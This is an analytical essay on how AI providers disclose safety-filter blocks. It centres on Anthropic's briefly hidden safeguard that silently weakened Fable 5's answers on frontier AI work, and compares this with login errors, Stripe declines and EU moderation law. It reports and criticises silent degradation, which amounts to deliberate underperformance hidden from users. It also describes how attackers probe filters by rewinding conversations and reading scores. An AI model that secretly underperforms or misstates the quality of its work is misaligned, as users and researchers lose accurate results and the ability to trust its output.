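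Open-model researcher Nathan Lambert made both complaints in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepted the visible cyber and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position in the name of safety, and asked why requests about AI research didn't simply trigger a downgrade like the others.

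Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers about chip design to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, he welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better.

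### The reversal

On 10 June, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. Starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time. API refusals would include a reason. Anthropic also said that mistakes could be reported through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its chat products, and an appeal form for API requests.

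The next day Anthropic revised the system card. According to the changelog, it replaced the description of the safeguard and removed the word "further" from another passage, to make clear that this was no longer a different kind of safeguard from the rest. It kept an account of the original only in the chapter on model welfare, which considers whether the model might have experiences that matter morally. There, Anthropic writes that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but the prototypes show that weakening a model in one area can have unwanted effects.

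Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It had justified the restriction in the system card as a way to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. In its statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries who might use Claude to optimise their own chips.

### Testing Anthropic's argument

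The apology included a short defence of the original reasoning, which Mowshowitz quotes in full. With its unstated final premise added, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time.
3. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so it can ship sooner and produce very few false positives.
4. Those gains are worth more than telling the affected people.

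A notice does help people probe a filter. Mowshowitz calls it an oracle, because anyone can use it to find out reliably what triggers the filter. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get past the cyber safeguards, and it restarted or rewound the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. Without a visible block, the attacker would have had no signal to rewind.

But people can also probe an invisible safeguard, though it takes more effort. Much frontier work has measurable results, so someone who asks for faster code for a chip can run the code and time it. A rival lab could also send the same tasks to several models and look for suspiciously poor results from Fable 5, and it could learn from the system card what to look for. A student with one slow program has nothing to compare it with. The secrecy would therefore have hidden more from the student than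 from the lab, except in work whose quality becomes clear only after a long and expensive training run.

Making filters more robust increases false positives, at least at first. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past a filter usually reaches only harmless material. This safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

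A large margin does not have to last, however. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in early August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules with expert advice, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. The reduction supports Anthropic's point about time, but because the filter was visible throughout, it also shows that a visible filter can become much narrower.

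The claim that an invisible safeguard can start out narrow is plausible, since people who don't know they have triggered it won't try to find its limits. Anthropic's evidence for "very few false positives" is weaker. The 0.03 per cent figure is an estimate of how much traffic the safeguard would affect, rightly or wrongly, so it would be just as low if most of those affected were students writing about chip design.

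Hiding the safeguards seems to have saved only days, because Anthropic announced the visible replacement about a day after the launch and promised it within the week. The quick replacement was cruder, and Anthropic warned that it would produce more false positives. But Anthropic had already accepted false positives in biology, where it blocked almost all queries at launch so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

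The unstated premise is the weakest, because a hidden false positive can waste much more of a user's time than a visible one. Mowshowitz argued that a clear downgrade in 0.3 per cent of cases would do less harm than a silent one in 0.03 per cent. If every flagged request is harmless, then out of 10,000 requests the visible safeguard wrongly flags 30 and the hidden one flags three. Users would lose two and a half hours in total if each visible mistake took five minutes to deal with, but 24 hours if each hidden one led someone to spend an eight-hour day looking for a fault in their own work.

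Users whom the safeguard never touched could also lose time. Mowshowitz imagined users worrying about 3 per cent of queries, which is 300 in this example. Spending five extra minutes checking each one would add another 25 hours. The times are invented, but even without this extra checking, the hidden version wastes less time overall only if each of its mistakes wastes less than ten times as much time as a visible one.

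Many people on social media were confident that the real rate was far above 0.03 per cent, but they had no way to check. Some already distrusted Anthropic because, as Goldman notes, developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes to Claude Code made the tool worse. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully repair trust.

### Finding a mistake that nobody can see

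Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so its staff could have reviewed a sample of the weakened answers. But a request for code to train a model across many chips may look the same whether it comes from a rival company or a university. The user could have explained the difference, but would not have known that the answer had been weakened. For the same reason, the appeal form that Anthropic announced with the reversal would have been useless a day earlier.

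Visible mistakes are easier to correct. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Timothy B. Lee reports that he asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time he published, the question received a normal answer. Whether or not his question prompted the fix, the downgrade was visible, so he could report it and any reader could try to reproduce it.

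Outsiders can also measure a visible filter. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered them all, while Fable 5's filters blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
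| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and Anthropic could retune the filter at any time. The result was still clear enough to be useful, since the filter blocked basic questions about giraffes and natural selection more often than questions about viruses. Each block produced an error message, so a program could count the blocks without anyone judging the quality of the answers.

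The same test would have revealed almost nothing about a hidden safeguard, because it would have recorded 120 answers, some of them wrong, and models make mistakes even without a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard lowered the share of correct answers on flagged questions from 90 to 80 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 200 answers from the weakened model and 200 from a full-strength one to detect the drop reliably. Most testers had no full-strength model for comparison, because Fable 5 was the only version of the model the public could use.

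### What silent degradation does to research

A doctoral student might ask Fable 5 to write two programs to test whether a new way of dividing training across chips beats the standard one. If only the new method triggered the safeguard, its program would come out slow, and the student would conclude that the idea doesn't work and perhaps publish that result. With a visible fallback, the student would know that two different models had written the programs and that the comparison was unfair.

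Hidden safeguards can also make benchmark scores misleading. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 per cent for Fable 5. It also reports that a filter intervened in 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts and that Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. Readers can see that the safeguards probably explain much of the gap, and outside testers can count the fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in their own runs. If the safeguards had silently weakened those attempts instead, the lower score would have looked like the limit of the model's ability.

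The distortion would have been greatest in the area the hidden safeguard covered. Governments and researchers want to know how much AI speeds up AI development. Anyone who used the public model to measure this would have got too low an answer, just when Anthropic considered the ability strong enough to restrict.

The hidden safeguard could also have confused research on whether models can be trusted. The Fable 5 system card assesses the risk that one of Anthropic's models might undermine research at other AI developers without being told to. Mowshowitz pointed out the tension between that worry and the new restriction. An outside tester who caught Fable 5 writing subtly bad training code could not have told whether the cause was a dangerous flaw in the model or a safeguard working as Anthropic intended.

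### The best case for hiding the safeguard

Anthropic's choice looks better compared with the alternatives. The company expected the worst offenders to ignore its terms of service. According to Mowshowitz, it later clarified that its main concern was foreign adversaries, against whom banning individual accounts achieves little. They could have learned the limits of a visible filter, which would also have caught many more innocent users. The hidden safeguard would have left 99.97 per cent of traffic unaffected and still given the rest some kind of answer, and a rival that failed to notice it might have wasted weeks on poor advice. Anthropic had also published the policy, so it was hiding individual decisions, not the safeguard's existence.

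Mowshowitz opposed the choice but thought it was the most user-friendly option if judged only by the model's outputs. He also observed that every AI company holds back some answers in ways users can't see, often through training. But training changes the model for everyone, so a benchmark can measure its effects. A safeguard that switches on for particular requests can weaken the work of someone who relied on the benchmark score without changing that score.

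The case for secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other safeguards. The company feared catastrophic misuse in biology and cybersecurity, yet it told users when those filters were triggered. It hid the safeguard for frontier development, even though it acknowledged in the system card that it was uncertain how severe that risk is. If the danger of probing justified secrecy, there was more reason to hide the biology filter. More likely, as Anthropic said, it hid this safeguard because it wanted to launch quickly and a robust visible filter for this category would have taken longer.

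### False positives after the change

Anthropic had predicted that making the safeguards visible would cause more false positives for a while. There was little time to check this with the first visible version before 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic suspended it for all users until 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a new cyber filter that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one. This increase was unrelated to the change of 10 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the old filter, and Anthropic trained the new one to block their technique. The biology filter improved in August, as described above. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that in September the cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of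 Claude Opus 5.

For frontier development, the best evidence is indirect. Frontier development is one of the three categories in which Anthropic charges for early refusals, and those three had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The frontier filter covers a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design for machine learning, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic has since added a similar filter to Claude Opus 5.5. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic promises a notice whenever that filter causes a fallback.

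By Anthropic's own ranking, a visible filter for this work had become one of its more precise ones within about three months. Without published rates, outsiders can't tell whether false positives rose in June and then fell, as Anthropic predicted, or never rose much. They also can't tell how many rivals' requests the visible filter misses, and a filter can lower its false positive rate by letting more of those requests through.

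## Login errors and card declines: where vague messages are deliberate

Security engineers recommended vague error messages long before AI providers had to decide what to reveal about their filters. Someone who mistypes a password normally sees a message that the username or password is wrong, although the website could easily specify which. Online shops are similarly vague when they decline a stolen card. In both cases the aim is to keep information from attackers, even though the vagueness also inconveniences honest people.

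### Why a login page doesn't name the wrong field

A login error that is too specific can reveal which accounts exist. MITRE's *CWE-203*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows this with a short login program that prints one message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password. An attacker can try usernames until the second message appears, and then has a valid username, which is half of what they need to log in. Security engineers call this account enumeration. MITRE accepts that separate messages may help honest users, but recommends a single message for both failures.

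The existence of an account can be sensitive even if nobody breaks into it. Hasegawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Privacy Threat to Identify Existence of a Target's Account*, asked 614 people in the United States which kinds of online service they would be uncomfortable with others knowing they used. About 82 per cent chose at least one, most often dating or pornography. A suspicious partner can type an email address into a dating site and read the reply without any technical skill. In a second survey, 45 per cent of people who used sensitive services had registered with an address that others knew.

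OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that promotes software security, applies the same rule to password resets and new accounts:

| Form | A message that reveals whether an account exists | A message that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Login | "Login failed, invalid user ID." | "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password." |
| Password reset | "This email address doesn't exist in our database." | A reset link will follow if the address is registered |
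| Sign-up | "This user ID is already in use." | An activation link is on its way to the address |

OWASP also recommends the generic login message for locked and disabled accounts. The message is false for users who typed everything correctly, and they could waste a long time trying old passwords. The site can avoid this by giving the real reason after someone enters the right password, which shows that the account is theirs.

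OWASP acknowledges that generic messages can confuse legitimate users, some of whom may give up after several tries. It lets each team weigh this drawback against how critical the application is. If a site keeps the more helpful message, OWASP suggests adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated attempts.

### Other signals that reveal an account

A vague error message hides whether an account exists only if nothing else in the response reveals it, and the response time often does. Websites store passwords as hashes, which are usually slow to calculate by design. In a simple login program that OWASP describes, the server calculates the hash only if the username exists. The two error messages are identical, but the one for a real account takes longer to arrive. The corrected program calculates the hash every time. Different status codes on identical error pages can also reveal whether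 an account exists.

The rest of the page can also reveal whether an account exists. In *Your affairs were never discrete*, the security researcher Troy Hunt tested the password reset form of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. It showed the same carefully worded message for every email address, but the text box and button disappeared if the address had an account.

Sign-up forms are the most common gap, because they have to react somehow when an address is already taken. Eesmaa (2025), in *Account Existence Leaks in Estonian Online Services*, tested 55 popular websites and apps. Every one of them revealed whether an address had an account, though not through every form:

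| Form | Tested | Revealed whether an account existed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 51 | 7 |
| Password reset | 50 | 33 |
| Sign-up | 50 | 50 |
| Change of email address | 34 | 33 |

So 44 services had a vague sign-in form but revealed on another page whether an address had an account. Their users put up with the vague message and got only a little protection, because a failed sign-in rarely alerts the account holder, whereas the other forms may send an email. But at 31 of the 55 services, Eesmaa could check an address without alerting its owner or facing a CAPTCHA. One method was to enter two passwords that didn't match in the sign-up form. The form rejected the attempt either way, but the error mentioned the address only if it was already registered.

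Of the 123 forms that leaked, 114 displayed an explicit error message, which Eesmaa takes as a sign that the companies had put convenience first. Timing was a smaller problem. On 29 of 167 website forms, the response times for registered and unregistered addresses differed by at least half a second. Eesmaa ran each test only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

Hasegawa and colleagues also found that 86 of 87 services revealed whether an account existed, mostly through the sign-up form. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* (2023) covered only login pages and found that 19 per cent of 31,000 leaked this information, largely because of the default settings in popular software such as WordPress. Most websites seem to keep it private on their login pages, even if they reveal it elsewhere.

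These studies counted leaks but didn't measure how many break-ins a vague message prevents or how many honest users it drives away. The case for vague login errors therefore rests mainly on reasoning about attackers, and the evidence suggests that many sites have the drawbacks of vague messages without the full benefit.

A site can close the gap and still tell honest users what happened. Eesmaa recommends that a sign-up form tell everyone to check their email, and that the site put the real answer there. A new user gets a link to finish registering, and an existing user learns that they already have an account. Only the owner of the address sees the answer, so a stranger who typed it in learns nothing. This can't work for usernames that people choose themselves, because a site has to reject a name that is taken and can't email the owner of a username it has no address for. After Eesmaa reported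 the leaks and sent formal data protection requests to companies that hadn't fixed them, 15 of the 55 services closed them completely.

### A 404 for something that exists

Servers can hide files and projects similarly. If an outsider requests a private resource, a 403 (Forbidden) response would confirm that it exists. GitHub, which hosts software projects, returns a 404 (Not Found) instead, so that nobody can find out whether a company has a private project by guessing its name. The 404 is accurate under *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), which defines the code as covering both a server that cannot find a resource and one that will not disclose that it exists.

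The vague 404 makes debugging harder for developers who are entitled to the resource but have made a mistake. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* has separate checklists for six kinds of access token, each of which may have expired or lack a permission. It also covers typing errors, because a stray slash at the end of the address produces a 404 too. A request with an unsupported method, such as trying to delete something that can only be read, gets the same response, although HTTP has a separate code for that error, 405.

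One developer sent GitHub a badly formed token and got a 404. In the forum post *Feature Request*, the developer says this was puzzling at first because the address was correct, and asks for a 401 instead.

It seems reasonable to ask GitHub to return a 401 for every badly formed token, whatever the address. The response would depend only on the token and reveal nothing about any project. An error for an unsupported method would also reveal nothing, provided the server checks the method before it looks for the project. A server has to be vague only where the answer depends on the secret. GitHub is much more helpful in some other cases. When a token has too few permissions, GitHub can return an error that identifies the problem, and a response header lists the permissions the request needs.

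### What Stripe tells the merchant and the customer

A login involves a website and a visitor, but in a card payment the merchant stands between the customer and the payment company. When a customer pays in an online shop, the merchant's software sends the card details to a payment company such as Stripe, which normally asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. If the payment fails, Stripe tells the merchant why, and the merchant decides what to show the customer. An AI developer is in much the same position, between the provider and the end user.

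Stripe's *Declines* separates failed payments into those that the bank declined, those that Stripe blocked (many of them through Radar, its fraud filter), and invalid API calls. In the sample response for a payment that Radar rated too risky, the type is `blocked`, the reason is `highest_risk_level` and the advice is `do_not_try_again`. The response also includes a sentence explaining to the seller that Stripe blocked the charge. Few of the AI providers' errors are as clear as this response, from which a merchant can tell that the code is fine, the bank was not involved, and a retry is pointless.

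For declined cards, Stripe has a long list of codes, each with advice on what to do next. As of October 2026, it includes these:

| Code | What the merchant learns | What the customer should learn |
|---|---|---|
| `incorrect_cvc` | The security code is wrong | To try again with the right code |
| `expired_card` | The card has expired | To use another card |
| `insufficient_funds` | The card has too little money | To pay another way |
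| `lost_card` or `stolen_card` | Someone has reported the card lost or stolen | Only that the payment failed |
| `fraudulent` | Stripe suspects fraud | Only that the payment failed |
| `merchant_blacklist` | The payment matches the merchant's own block list | Only that the payment failed |

For the last three rows, Stripe instructs merchants to present the failure as a `generic_decline`, the code for a card declined without a known reason. Stripe doesn't explain why, but the reasons are easy to guess. A thief who learns that a card has been reported stolen can switch to another, and the owner who reported it doesn't need the message. Someone who learns that they are on a block list can try again with a different email address.

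Yet Stripe discloses some details that a login page would hide. It has separate error codes for a wrong card number and a wrong security code, so a thief with a stolen number could learn that the number is good and only the security code, usually three digits, is missing. By MITRE's reasoning, that reveals part of the credentials. But honest shoppers often mistype these digits, and a payment company can stop guessing in other ways, such as blocking a card after too many attempts.

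The generic decline can mislead honest customers, as well as thieves, about why a payment failed. Stripe uses it both when the reason is unknown and when Stripe itself blocked the payment, and in both cases it advises the customer to contact the card issuer. But when Stripe blocks a payment, it doesn't obtain the issuer's authorisation, so the customer is sent to the wrong company, and the bank may have no decline to explain.

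The merchant can resolve this because the full response shows who blocked the payment. If one of the merchant's own rules blocked a legitimate customer, Stripe lets the merchant add them to an allow list, which lets later payments through but doesn't retry the failed one. The message to the customer can therefore say very little, as long as the merchant they complain to knows more.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

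MITRE's *CWE-209*, which covers error messages, recommends giving only the minimal details useful to the intended audience "and no one else". Stripe gives its two audiences different amounts of detail, and an AI provider can do the same. In the household chemicals application, the API could return `safety_block` and the category "dangerous chemicals". The developer would log both but tell the end user only that a safety filter had blocked the question and that rewording it might help. Qwen Cloud already advises developers not to show its raw messages to end users.

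However, end users should usually learn a little more than shoppers using Stripe do. A shopper whose card is declined can try another one without knowing the reason, but someone whose question was blocked may just ask it again unless they know a filter blocked it.

The comparison with card declines is weaker when the developer is the one probing the filter. A merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment, so merchants and Stripe both want to stop fraud. An AI developer pays for answers, which a block withholds. A card thief could pose as a merchant to see the detailed codes, but payment companies generally check who their merchants are before paying them. Opening an AI account often takes little more than an email address and a payment card, so anything a provider tells all developers also reaches people who signed up to test the filter. OpenAI's safety identifiers can tell end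 users apart, but they can't show whether a developer is honest. A provider could reserve the most detailed errors for organisations it has vetted, much as Eesmaa would give the real answer only to the owner of the email address.

A plain notice is easier to defend for a safety filter than for a login page, because each response reveals less. A login page can disclose in one response whether another person has an account on a dating site. That is why Hasegawa and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs useless against a partner or coworker, who needs only a few attempts. A safety block reveals only that the filter stopped one particular text, which the sender already had. Working out what the filter blocks in general takes many requests, and meanwhile the provider can limit or suspend the account, or retrain the filter so that the old results no longer apply.

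As on a login page, a vague error message fails if even one overlooked signal reveals what it was meant to hide. If a provider reported every block as a server error, anyone probing the filter could largely rule out an outage by sending a harmless question right afterwards. The response time may also differ, because a blocked prompt may never reach the model.

More detailed errors are riskier, as another of MITRE's examples shows. A badly written program compares a password with the correct one character by character and stops at the first mistake. The check takes longer when more characters are right before that mistake, so an attacker can work out the password one character at a time. A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, but this feedback reduces the search to at most 208 guesses, 26 for each position. A filter's score could help an attacker in a similar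 way, though less reliably. They could change one word, see whether the score went down, and keep the change if it did.

An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "not blocked" would notice no difference after most small changes to a request. MITRE also advises against revealing the methods used to detect an error, because attackers can use such details to refine their next attempt. OpenRouter returns the phrase that triggered a prompt injection block, which seems to conflict with that advice. A code that identifies the cause as a safety filter reveals much less about how the filter works.

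## Content moderation law: the duty to give reasons

In the European Union, an online service that removes or hides something a user posted must normally tell the user what it did and why. This duty comes from Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal content. Lawmakers wrote Article 17 with services such as social networks and marketplaces in mind, and it probably does not cover a blocked request to an AI model. But they faced the same conflict as AI providers, since a reason that helps an honest user can also help a spammer.

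### What a statement of reasons contains

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. The provider owes the affected user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons if it does any of the following because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms:

- restricts the visibility of particular content, for example by removing, blocking or demoting it
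- suspends, ends or restricts payments
- suspends or ends the service, in whole or in part
- suspends or closes the user's account

Suppose a filter on a cleaning forum removes a post that asks which products should never be stored on the same shelf. The statement might contain the following:

| What Article 17 requires | In this case |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | The forum has removed the post everywhere, permanently |
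| The facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report | The post seemed to ask how to make toxic gas, and nobody had reported it |
| Any use of automated means | A classifier found the post and removed it |
| The law or contract term, and why the content breaks it | The rule on dangerous chemicals, with an explanation |
| The ways to challenge the decision | The forum's complaint form, a dispute settlement body or a court |

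The user would know that a filter, not a bug, had removed the post, and which policy area was involved. Article 17 requires the statement to be as precise as reasonably possible and to give the user enough information to challenge the decision, but it does not expressly require a score, a threshold or the words that triggered the filter. Azure's error for a blocked prompt already includes much of this, such as the category and a link to the policy, but it contains advice to change the prompt, not instructions for disputing the block.

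The exceptions are narrow. A provider need not send a statement of reasons about deceptive, high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam). It is also exempt if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it is acting on an official order against illegal content. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that there is no general exception for cases where a notice would be disproportionate, even though explanations could in theory help people get around moderation.

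The spam exception could still cover a lot of moderation. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion for a Dutch court, cites figures from the social network X for the Netherlands. Between October 2024 and March 2025, X took about 4.5 million actions under its own terms, and 97 per cent of them fell under "Platform Manipulation and Spam". That category may be wider than the legal exception, but judging by these figures, a law can let a platform withhold reasons from spammers and still protect nearly everyone else.

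### Shadow banning and complaints

Shadow banning means reducing the reach of a post or account without telling its owner. The owner still sees the posts as usual and may conclude that nobody is interested in them. Silent degradation has a similar effect on someone using an AI model.

Article 17 requires a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules to say so. The duty does not cover ordinary ranking, where a post ranks low because few people like it. Users may find it hard to prove which happened. Leerssen notes that demotion in a recommendation feed is subtler by design than an account's disappearance from search, which anyone can check.

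Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms, the hosting services that also make users' content public. Platforms must offer a free electronic complaint system for at least six months after the decision, and they can't decide complaints by automated means alone. A private file store owes its users reasons but not this complaint system, and small companies are generally exempt from providing it. According to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the European Commission treats robust appeals as a core obligation in its preliminary findings, and companies that fall short risk fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue. OpenAI lets developers appeal to its support team when it suspends their access, but under its own rules.

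### Danny Mekić against X

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. His post included the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated system flagged the post. X then hid his account from search suggestions, left his posts out of search results and stopped showing them to people who didn't follow him.

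Mekić learned of the restriction from other users. When he wrote to X, an automatic reply referred him to the help centre. X reviewed the post and lifted the restriction on 16 October, again without telling him. X did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until its lawyers sent a letter in January 2024.

Mekić, who had a paid account, sued without a lawyer under the EU's small claims procedure. X argued that Article 17 did not apply because it had restricted a whole account, not specific content, and that sending such notices would be disproportionate given the number of posts it handles. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected both arguments on 5 July. It found that hiding an account also hides its posts, and that X had offered no evidence that notices were unworkable. The judge added that the DSA holds large platforms to a higher standard of transparency, so X could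 not use its size as an excuse.

None of X's messages met the standard. The automatic reply did not disclose the restriction, and the January letter gave the reason for it but did not explain how to challenge it.

In Mekić's case against X, the court found a breach of Article 17 in its reasoning but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the missing notice. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes that the court declared X in violation, which overstates the result. The court awarded Mekić $1.87, a share of his subscription fee, for breach of contract, and ordered X to give him a proper contact point or pay €100 a day. On this reading, a platform that withholds its reasons until someone sues may owe that person almost nothing for not giving them, so regulators have to provide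 the deterrent.

### Which details X could withhold

X made its main case for secrecy in a parallel lawsuit. Mekić had requested his personal data, including information about automated decisions, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. X replied that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, which it feared he would publish. In an order of 4 July, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that X had barely substantiated this claim. The judge noted that Mekić had not asked for the algorithm and had no right to it, but that X should have told him about the restriction when it imposed it. The court gave X a month to hand over the data, including his entries in Guano, its log of actions taken on accounts, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

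X released the log entries with large parts blacked out, and appealed. It now argued that, with access, malicious actors could compare log entries with posts and work out which words its system detects. AI providers have the same worry about probing.

Irion and colleagues answered it in their opinion, which they wrote unpaid and without seeing the hidden entries. They argued that the log records the results of moderation but not the logic behind it, and that nobody would be surprised that X looks for the word in Mekić's post. Reconstructing a modern moderation system takes repeated, large-scale analysis, and the results soon go out of date. People can also detect many restrictions without the log. The three researchers accepted, however, that the risk grows as a user asks for more detail about how a decision was made.

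The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full entries itself and ruled on 14 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X could not withhold its content labels because of a general risk of circumvention, as it had no concrete indication that showing them to this user would cause any. The court reached a similar view on the spam filter's labels, which were few and partly outdated. But X could leave out employees' names. It could also leave out the exact times of automated actions, because bots could exploit knowledge of how fast the system reacts and the date alone was enough for Mekić.

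AI providers could review their error messages in the same way, field by field, with a specific reason for each field they omit. The ruling is weaker support for putting a category in every error, because Mekić received old labels about one account after more than two years of litigation, while an API could return a new label within a second, thousands of times a day.

### Does Article 17 cover a blocked API request?

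To rely on Article 17, a developer would have to show that the AI provider is a hosting service, that the blocked text came from a recipient of that service, and that the provider restricted the text for one of the reasons in the law.

**Hosting service.** The DSA's recitals list cloud computing among hosting services, and many AI APIs let developers store files. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' inputs and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users configure. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three basic categories: hosting, caching and mere conduit (passing information along).

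Barata's doubt seems stronger for an API. A developer sends a prompt to get an answer, not to have the prompt stored. The provider may keep a copy to look for misuse, but the developer didn't ask it to.

The European Commission has not settled whether Article 17, which applies to hosting services, covers ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties by January 2027, such as assessing risks to elections and to minors (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But the DSA doesn't state whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that the status of its chat function remains open.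 The status of an API, which has no public website of its own, is even less settled. Anthropic limits its own DSA report to Claude.ai, and considers only some aspects of that service to be in scope.

Article 17 covers information provided by a recipient, which can be a company or a person. A prompt clearly qualifies because the developer or the end user provides it, but the model writes the answer. Even on a generous reading, then, Article 17 would fit blocked prompts much better than blocked answers.

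The duty to give reasons applies when a provider restricts that information. Blocking a prompt doesn't make it less visible to anyone, because a prompt has no audience. A developer could argue instead that each block suspends the service "in part", but that stretches the words, since the next request goes through as usual. A suspended account would easily qualify, provided that the service counts as hosting.

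Article 17 also applies only if the provider acted because it considered the text illegal or contrary to its terms. AI companies might deny that they did, since Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and OpenAI says a safety notice does not mean it has found a violation. The Mekić ruling suggests that this defence would fail, because the court applied Article 17 even though X's system had flagged his post only as a possible violation.

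An ordinary blocked request probably falls outside Article 17, mainly because the provider is not hosting the prompt and nobody else was going to see it. The article would apply more naturally if a provider deleted a file that a developer had stored with it, or removed a custom GPT from a public directory.

The GDPR applies whether or not a service hosts content, but it protects people, not companies, and its rules on automated decisions cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Amsterdam court found such an effect because Mekić used his account professionally and could have faced serious consequences if X had reported him to an American child protection organisation. One blocked question about bleach would hardly qualify, though a lasting ban on a named end user might.

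### The older rules for business users

Many developers are businesses, and since 2019 the EU has had a separate law for businesses that depend on platforms. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1150, a platform that restricts or suspends a seller's offers must give its reasons by the time the measure takes effect. If it ends the seller's access altogether, it must normally give 30 days' notice. The reasons must include the specific facts and the contract terms. A platform can withhold its reasons if the law forbids disclosure, or if it cuts off a seller who has repeatedly broken its terms.

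Under the regulation, platforms and search engines have to explain the main factors in their rankings, but they don't have to reveal algorithms, or details that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. EU lawmakers had therefore already written an exception for information that helps people cheat, but they did not put a general one in Article 17 three years later.

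The regulation does not cover AI APIs because it applies to services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores. A developer who buys a model's answers and builds them into a product is a customer of the AI company, which does not introduce the developer to any consumers. A store inside a chatbot where businesses sell their own apps would come much closer to being covered.

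The 2019 regulation appears to be still in force, but it may not last long. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission has proposed repealing it because newer laws, including the DSA, have superseded it. The repeal was still a proposal in March 2026, when Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, warned that another law relies on the regulation's definitions. The similarly named omnibus that took effect in July is a separate law on AI, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows.

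### The Santa Clara Principles

A company can follow a voluntary standard whatever its legal category. Civil society groups and academics published the *Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* in 2018 and expanded them in 2021. Under the principles, companies should notify every user whose content they remove, whose account they suspend, or whom they otherwise act against for breaking the rules. The notice should identify the content and the specific rule, and explain how the company detected the problem and how the user can appeal.

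Much of this matches Article 17, but the DSA has a closed list of exceptions, while under the principles a company can make its own if it sets them out clearly in its rules. The principles give spam, phishing and malware as examples, so a company can withhold reasons on security grounds more readily under them than under the DSA.

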